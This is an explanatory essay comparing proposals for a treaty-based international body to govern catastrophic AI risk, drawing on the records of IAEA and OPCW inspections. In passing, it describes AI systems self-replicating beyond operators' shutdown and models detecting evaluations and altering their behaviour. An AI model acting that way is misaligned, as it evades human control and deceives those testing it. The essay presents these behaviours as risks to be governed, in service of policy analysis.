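# How a treaty-based international body for catastrophic AI risk could be designed

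## What is being proposed, and by whom?

A treaty-based body for catastrophic AI risk is an international organisation that governments would create by treaty to prevent disasters from advanced artificial intelligence. No such organisation exists, but since 2023 researchers, campaigners and some governments have called for one, and a few have drafted treaty texts with numbered articles. Most proposals draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, or the equivalent agency for chemical weapons. Despite that shared model, the proposals differ considerably. Some would ban the most powerful AI systems, and others would license them. One would start with the United States and China in charge, and another would give the body its own AI laboratory.

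### How a treaty makes an organisation

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. A government usually joins by signing the treaty and later ratifying it, often with its parliament's consent. A state that does neither is not normally bound by it. Bilateral treaties are between two states, and multilateral treaties are among more than two. In a framework convention, such as the UN climate convention, states first agree on aims, principles and a procedure, and leave most of the hard obligations to later agreements, called protocols.

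One binding AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) points out that each country can also decide how the treaty applies to private companies. This is a large gap because private companies build most frontier AI.

Treaties usually create an organisation in one of their articles. For example, Article III of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets up an "International Superintelligence Agency" with three organs. All members sit in an assembly, the Conference of the Parties, which sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects a smaller Executive Council. The council brings compliance problems to the assembly and recommends changes to the treaty's annexes. The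 third organ is a secretariat of permanent staff. In most organisations of this type, the council runs affairs between meetings of the assembly, while the secretariat, led by a director-general, sends out inspectors and writes the reports that the council debates.

A treaty-based body has no territory, police force or power to tax. It can do only what its members wrote into the treaty or agreed to afterwards. Its inspectors can enter a data centre only because the host government agreed to let them in. That is why drafters spend so many pages on provisions that look administrative. Adding a missing power later requires the members' agreement, and the governments with the most to hide have strong reasons to refuse.

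### What the body would be for

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm across borders, chiefly from loss of human control over AI or from its use in biological, cyber or military attacks. For example, Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe how a terrorist group might use AI to engineer a new pathogen, and how an autonomous system might pursue unintended goals and copy itself faster than its operators can shut the copies down.

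The likelihood of any of this is still disputed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those surveyed, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. In the paper's title, "superintelligence" means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

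The proposals concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Drafters usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times more. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but it is useful because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas people often discover what a model can do only after it has been trained.

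### The case for a body

The simplest argument for an international body is that the harm would cross borders. A government can regulate every AI company in its own country and still lose citizens to a pathogen that somebody designed with a foreign model.

A second argument is that each government fears losing its lead to a rival if it holds back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next contender would probably catch up within a couple of years. On their account, restraint protects anyone only if it covers all countries.

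*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three risks of an AI race: a rival might overtake the country that started it, the race might set off a war, or humans might lose control of what they build. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new and changes the strategic logic of racing.

The usual model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. That model fits AI if the winner gets a usable weapon or a much richer economy, but fits badly if the most likely result is a system that nobody controls. A government that expected that result would be glad to hold back as long as its rival did too, and its main difficulty would be that it cannot see what the rival is doing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory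 to examine the common assumption that pausing superintelligence runs against a state's self-interest. Its subtitle suggests that self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium.

The body would need penalties to make governments comply if they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but trustworthy inspections might be most of what they need if they mainly lack assurance that others will comply. It is far from clear which situation the leading powers think they are in. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is prisoner's-dilemma thinking, but they also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

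Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take international cooperation. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, so no single government oversees the whole chain.

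### The case against

Critics answer that such a body would come too late, would fail to enforce its rules, or would enforce them too well.

Critics who expect a treaty-based body to be slow point to the record of the IAEA, which Maas and Villalobos (2023) summarise in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI organisations. The agency was founded in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997. That process took forty years, whereas forecasts often put drastic change from AI only a few years away. Advocates reply that a text written in advance saves time once a crisis makes governments willing to act. That is reasonable, but the body would still need trained inspectors.

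Governments also might not sign. Maas and Villalobos cite Drexel and Depp's view that oversight this intrusive may be prohibitively hard to negotiate, even if it could work technically. The general record of treaties is also discouraging. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others titled "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Treaties did better when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. An AI safety treaty would not normally be a trade treaty, although one that controlled chip sales would come close.

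Some critics reject the nuclear comparison because AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. Belfield answers that this is true of the finished model, but making one takes huge, expensive sites full of specialised chips, which inspectors could monitor much as they monitor uranium enrichment. This is a good answer, but it does little to address models that have already leaked, and it depends on frontier training continuing to need such large sites. Belfield accepts the second point, saying the whole scheme would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training across many places.

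Critics also worry about overreach, which would be a greater problem if the body worked perfectly. Howard, another critic in Maas and Villalobos's review, argues that central control over frontier AI would have illiberal effects and would favour companies that are already powerful, along with anyone willing to steal their models. Scher and colleagues concede much of this about their own plan, writing that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and open "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the present course carries more of that last risk. Both sides accept many of the same drawbacks, so they disagree mostly about how dangerous the alternative is.

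### Five designs

The earliest of the five is a short treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Miotti wrote it while at the AI company Conjecture, and Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author. It would ban civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require developers between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to show that they follow safeguards. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would make GPT-4 illegal, which on Belfield's figures is at twenty times the cap. The treaty would not itself create an international body. Its parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith to set one up, and that body would verify compliance, adjust the limits and study how to control powerful AI. Miotti was still calling for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

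Cass-Beggs, Clare, Dimowo and Kara published their proposal for a framework convention in 2024 through the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. States would first agree on broad aims, including a fair share of AI's benefits, and then negotiate protocols, starting with one on safety. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by assessed risk. Systems in the lowest tier would face no common rules, those in the second would need a licence, those in the third could exist only inside one international laboratory, and nobody could build those in the fourth until adequate safeguards existed. Five institutions would run this system: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, the laboratory, and an adjudicator for disputes. Singapore's foreign minister has since taken up the general form, though not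 these details. He floated a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September 2026 but said it was too late for a halt, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

Belfield, at the University of Cambridge, proposed four linked institutions in September 2024 but did not draft a treaty. National regulators would examine training runs above a compute threshold, which was around 10^26 FLOP at the time. An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and spread access to the technology. It would both promote frontier AI and keep it safe, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory regime. The United States and its allies would run frontier training as a joint venture with companies.

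Scholefield and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, and Martin, an independent researcher, proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in March 2025. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. AI Safety Institutes, the state testing bodies that Britain, the United States and others have set up, would do most of the model audits and choose the threshold. If they judged a risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Of the five proposals, this one would need the fewest new institutions, because it relies on a network of national institutes. Scholefield and colleagues say only that an international institution "may" be useful for inspections.

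The most detailed draft, and the strictest about new development, came in November 2025 from Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. It would prohibit superintelligence, all new training above 10^24 FLOP and certain kinds of AI research, but current AI applications could stay in use. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* describes a body led by an Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China and would decide unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body beneath it would track chips and check how their owners use them. The drafters say the political will for such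 an agreement does not yet exist.

### Where the five sit among the alternatives

Maas and Villalobos also describe ways to govern AI across borders without a new organisation. A country or bloc with a large market can regulate its own companies and rely on the effects spreading abroad, lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, and existing organisations can extend their work to AI. Some scholars prefer to use existing organisations because they expect no major treaty soon.

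Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new organisations and sorted them into seven models by function. The table matches the parts of the five designs to those models. The matches are approximate because several parts serve more than one function.

| Model | Existing example | Where it appears in the five designs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | The commission of Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
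| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | The G20 | The yearly review conference of Miotti; the conference of the parties of Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | The International Civil Aviation Organization | The institute network of Scholefield and colleagues; the common standards of Belfield |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | The IAEA's safeguards department | All five, most heavily Scher and colleagues |
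| Stabilisation and emergency response | The Financial Stability Board | The hotline and emergency plans of Miotti |
| International joint research | The physics laboratory CERN | The laboratory of Cass-Beggs and colleagues; the allied partnership of Belfield |
| Distribution of benefits or access | The vaccine alliance Gavi | The agency of Belfield; the benefit-sharing protocols of Cass-Beggs and colleagues |

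Enforcement is the only function all five share, and they disagree about what to combine with it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let an international laboratory build systems they consider too risky for anyone else. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from their rules. Belfield would have one agency both police and promote frontier AI. Maas and Villalobos leave open whether one organisation should hold several of these functions, and they name the IAEA, with its dual mandate, as the obvious precedent.

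## What do the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies do, and how well?

The IAEA's founding Statute establishes its dual mandate and requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that none of its help serves a military purpose. Because the Statute alone does not give inspectors access to a country, each state signs a separate safeguards agreement with the agency that sets out what the state must report and where inspectors may go.

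### How IAEA safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covering all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are exempt, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites. The IAEA therefore mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

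Once a state's agreement with the IAEA is in force, the state declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit the plants to confirm that they match the declared designs. The operators then keep accounts of the material. The government sends these accounts to the IAEA, which checks them much as an auditor checks a company's books.

About once a year, each plant's operator measures everything on site and calculates the "material unaccounted for":

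*unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

With perfect measurements and no theft, the answer would be zero. In practice it rarely is, because some material sticks to the pipes and every instrument has some error. The uncertainty grows with the size of the plant. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of about 80 kg, enough for around ten bombs.

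On a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors read the accounting records, count and weigh containers, measure the radiation coming from them and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that nobody can open without leaving a mark. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

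All of this concerns material that the state has declared. The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional second agreement, in 1997 to look for what a state might be hiding, and around 140 states now have it in force. Those states also declare their uranium mines, their centrifuge workshops and any fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take swabs that can reveal microscopic traces of uranium.

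If the IAEA still considers a state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection of a place outside the routine list. The state must normally consent, but the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can legally oblige it to allow the visit by declaring it essential and urgent. If the state still refuses, nobody can force entry.

The board also decides whether a state is complying. If it finds that a state is not, the Statute requires it to report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can withdraw technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto those sanctions, and these are the same five countries that the NPT exempts from full inspection.

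### How much missing material matters

To decide how large a loss of nuclear material should cause alarm, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it is higher than the amount in an actual weapon. For example, a significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, while the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg.

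| Material | Significant quantity | Standard detection-time goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

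The time goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates one to three weeks for pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and one to three months for plutonium that a state must first extract from spent fuel. If inspectors came much less often, a state might build a bomb before they arrived. The agency relaxes some of these goals for states where it has found no sign of hidden activity.

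### How the OPCW inspects

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Unlike the NPT, the convention bans the weapons for everyone. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, which completed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents worldwide. This is probably the best result any disarmament inspectorate has achieved.

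The OPCW's longer-term job is to check that the civilian chemical industry is not making weapons. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which members can amend. Schedule 1 covers agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses in bulk, such as phosgene. Companies report to a national authority, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. The reporting threshold is one tonne a year for most Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. Large plants making other organic chemicals must also report, since many of them could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

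OPCW inspectors made about 240 routine visits a year to such plants before the Covid pandemic. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant. On site they check that the plant matches its declaration and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Companies worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, the host can protect them through "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are unrelated to chemical weapons. Worries about secrecy can also prevent an inspection system from being set up. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological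 Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

The OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member state. The director-general must notify the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The host has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That takes 31 of the 41 members, so a government with only a handful of loyal allies cannot block an inspection. The host can still delay access. It has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours, counted from the team's arrival in the country, to let it inside. Inspectors can monitor the exits while they wait.

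No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, may have to reveal intelligence sources, and invites a request against itself. The possibility of an inspection might still deter cheating, but after almost thirty years without a request, nobody knows whether one would work against a government determined to resist.

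### Sites that inspectors missed

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Under Iraq's safeguards agreement, inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong, while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA learned the extent of this work only in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to that failure.

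Nuclear inspectors missed secret work in Iran and Syria as well as in Iraq. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that turned out to be an almost finished nuclear reactor. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the reactor as similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon, and says that Syria had also hidden a plant that made the reactor's fuel and a site that stored it.

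In all three countries, outsiders found the secret programme before the IAEA did. All three programmes depended heavily on undeclared sites. The accounting system makes it hard to steal material from a plant that inspectors already visit, so a state that wants to cheat has reason to build another plant. Syria never accepted the Additional Protocol, so its reactor does not show whether the protocol would have helped.

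### Violations that went unpunished

North Korea's case shows how well the IAEA can detect a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA laboratories analysed samples and found that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, then announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but the Council only called on it to comply. A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

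The Syrian reactor case ended better, though the Security Council took no action after the IAEA board found Syria in breach and reported it in 2011. Bashar al-Assad's government kept obstructing the investigation until rebels overthrew it in 2024. The new authorities cooperated, and the board closed the case in September 2026, just over nineteen years after the Israeli air strike, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026).

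The OPCW ran into the same obstacle in Syria. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW experts soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, and the OPCW's investigators later blamed Syrian forces for several more attacks. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

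### Iran, from sanctions to war

Enforcement worked for a time in Iran. After the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The sanctions led to negotiations and then the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran then expanded enrichment and, from 2021, restricted inspectors' access.

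On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency has still not seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is.

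Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared (IAEA, 2025), but not to the bombed ones. They stopped all field work in February 2026, when a new war broke out between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other. In June, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had just resumed field work with a routine inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 19 November 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter.

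The most serious gap is in inspectors' knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. When they last verified it, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks, but by November 2026 its inspectors had not seen the material for 17 months.

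The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after its June 2025 finding, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States described the delay as patience but acknowledged that the Statute made the referral mandatory. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that new Council action is unlikely because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any resolution. The Council's older sanctions had already returned in September 2025, but only because the 2015 deal contained a procedure for restoring them that no veto could block.

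Iran blames the attacks for its refusal to allow inspections. It says that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible and that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to strike again. The four Western governments answer that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations and that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. The attacks may partly explain Iran's conduct after 13 June 2025, but they do not explain the earlier breach, because the board made its finding the day before the bombing.

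Iran also wants guarantees that nobody will misuse what it tells inspectors. States would have a similar worry about an AI treaty, because an attacker could use the locations of their largest data centres to choose targets. They would need some reason to believe that the international body would keep those locations confidential.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. It finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example as a warning about policies that failed. But copying the inspection system itself requires the technologies to be alike in the ways that make inspection work.

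Afina and Lewis argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which nobody can make without special materials that inspectors can detect in tiny traces. AI is essentially software with many uses. Belfield, who proposes that inspectors monitor the large sites where companies train frontier models, argues that the hardware should be easier to track than nuclear equipment. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies. He also cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a body could track them without monitoring ordinary computing.

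Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, also thinks that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. He writes that tracking the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but that tracking the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. Inspectors could therefore miss hidden sites, as they did in Iraq.

Belfield's reply works for chips, because an inspector can count them and compare the total with the accounts, but it does not work for trained models. If somebody takes uranium from a plant, the accounts should eventually show a gap, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place, so no stocktaking would reveal the theft. A body could still guard against theft by checking a developer's security.

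Inspectors also cannot measure what an AI system can do in the way that they measure uranium. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, so Belfield would use it as a first filter and then have state institutes test the models. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models, unlike uranium, can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. This objection still stands, and it seems to me the most serious that critics raise.

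It also leaves the body without a timetable. The IAEA can set a one-month goal for highly enriched uranium because physicists know roughly how long it takes to make a bomb from it. Brundage notes that the 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year from having enough material for a weapon. For AI, he thinks some dangerous changes might take months and others hours, minutes or even seconds, and nobody yet knows which. The OPCW's 108-hour limit for letting challenge inspectors into a site would be far too long if a developer could delete or move the evidence in an afternoon.

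Critics also say that governments do not agree on the danger. Wasil notes that the atomic bombings of 1945 made the nuclear threat obvious, whereas experts still argue about whether and how AI might cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce better evidence about what remains disputed. This reply is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a government can accept that terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen without believing that its own companies might lose control of a model.

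Nuclear history suggests that agreement on the danger would not be enough to produce a treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Everybody knew what the bomb could do, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one study in Hatz's review, it did so because it suspected the plan would lock in American dominance. On the same account, the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If that is right, an AI treaty would need the United States and China to see a shared interest in restraint, and fear alone might not create that interest.

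Belfield, answering critics who call the IAEA a failure, says that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. In 2023, even Afina and Lewis, who reject the comparison with AI, gave the agency much of the credit for preventing proliferation, "including thus far in Iran", a judgment that looks much weaker now. Brundage observes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet the country was still bombed. The record supports Belfield on inspections at declared sites, but it gives little reason to expect that an inspectorate could make a determined government comply.

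Belfield's list of objections omits another weakness in the comparison. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI body would have to inspect the countries with the most powerful AI. Belfield expects that his agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to American chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could not reassure the United States about Chinese training runs, or China about American ones. The OPCW is a better precedent because the United States and Russia both let its inspectors watch them destroy their chemical weapons, although both had already decided that they could do without those weapons.

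## Which risks should the treaty cover?

Drafters have to decide which harms the inspections should prevent before they can decide what inspectors may examine. Most people who want a treaty-based body for AI would keep the list of harms short, but they disagree about what belongs on it. Many governments would also see little reason to join a body that dealt only with those harms.

### The case for a short list

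In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other company leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need an international agency like the IAEA. The new agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release them. It would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave other matters to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Models below a high capability threshold would need no licence or audit.

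"Governance of superintelligence", a 2023 post from OpenAI, proposed exempting AI models below a capability threshold from international regulation. The exemption would apparently have covered everything OpenAI was selling at the time, since the post described existing systems as about as risky as other internet technologies. The argument for it is sound despite OpenAI's commercial interest. If inspectors also had to rule on chatbots' political opinions, they would have less time to inspect dangerous training runs and would make many more enemies.

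Existential risk is a narrower category than catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it, so a treaty limited to existential risk might not cover it. Most later proposals use the wider category.

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) argues for the short list on diplomatic grounds. The proposal leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because governments with very different values will not agree on them. The European Union would launch the organisation, and states, companies, researchers and civil society would jointly run it. The organisation would keep a register of the interfaces that connect customers' software to high-risk models, and would remove anyone who broke the rules.

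Yet Bayer expects the organisation to grow, and it could later add branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. A government that joined because those subjects were excluded would have good reason to worry about that plan.

### Governing only the top tier

Written for the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva group that works on technology and security, Daniel Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) sets out a fuller structure with three layers. The first, a binding core, would cover loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, but only for systems above a very high threshold of compute and capability. In the second, states would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters, such as shared methods for testing models and a common format for reporting incidents. The third would leave everything else to national governments, including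 rules on content, data, deployment and industrial policy.

Stauffacher thinks most attempts at international coordination fail because they try to govern AI as a whole. Countries can regulate chatbots differently without endangering one another, and they need a binding agreement only where one country's failure could be a disaster for all of them.

His model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments picked out the banks whose failure would endanger the global system, rather than writing a single banking law for the world. They agreed that those banks should hold extra capital, face closer supervision and plan for their own orderly collapse. Regulators choose the banks by size, complexity, links to other banks and how hard they would be to replace. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) names 29 banks, the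 same number as the first list in 2011. The board now also lists insurers that must plan for failure, but the group of banks has stayed small.

This is good evidence that governments can single out a dangerous top tier and leave the rest alone, but weaker evidence for a treaty. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025) explains that national authorities impose the extra capital in line with international standards. Those standards are not themselves binding law, and no international inspectors visit the banks. Governments also have a strong reason to comply, because a large bank's collapse usually hurts its home country first. A government that expects to gain military power from a frontier model may not have a comparable reason.

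### Three versions of the list

Stauffacher says that his list of risks comes from the proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, launched it in Geneva in July 2026 with ICT4Peace and others. In Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the drafters say that it would focus narrowly on the most severe risks and would not harmonise all AI regulation. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes its five parts:

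- an accord that defines unacceptable uses
- a common protocol for identifying and managing risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
- an insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety standards
- a "two-key" rule, under which the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from both the developer and an independent overseer before release

The Compact's backers name four categories of extreme risk. But ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) says its minimum safeguards target only two "ultimate dangers", and Stauffacher's core differs from both.

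| Risk | The Compact's four categories | The Compact's two "ultimate dangers" | Stauffacher's binding core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, as weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, as weapons of mass destruction | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Not named | Not named |
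| Military harm | Partly, through nuclear command systems | Only weapons of mass destruction | Yes |

People who worked together on one launch therefore drew the boundary in three places. Negotiators from rival governments would probably find it harder still.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026), an article by a supporter of the Compact, argues that the two countries could agree on which risks to cover. Its evidence includes a May 2026 statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, which suggests agreement about misuse. The article makes its case less confidently for loss of control, which it calls "the most debated and difficult to define" of the four risks.

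### What a narrow treaty would leave out

Many of the dangers on these lists are remote for many countries, and the lists leave out the problems that AI already causes them. Stauffacher favours a narrow core but describes those problems at length. Call centres, transcription and junior software work have helped poorer countries to develop, and AI can now do much of that work. Data centres compete for electricity in regions where hundreds of millions of people have none. Models work worse in thousands of African, Asian and Pacific languages because developers train them mostly on English, Chinese and a few others.

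Countries that depend on foreign computing face additional risks. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 caused banking, payment and transport outages in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A treaty on training frontier models would not have helped those countries.

Poorer states have also had little say so far. Stauffacher cites a 2024 finding by a UN advisory body that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He warns that these countries will reject a binding treaty if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

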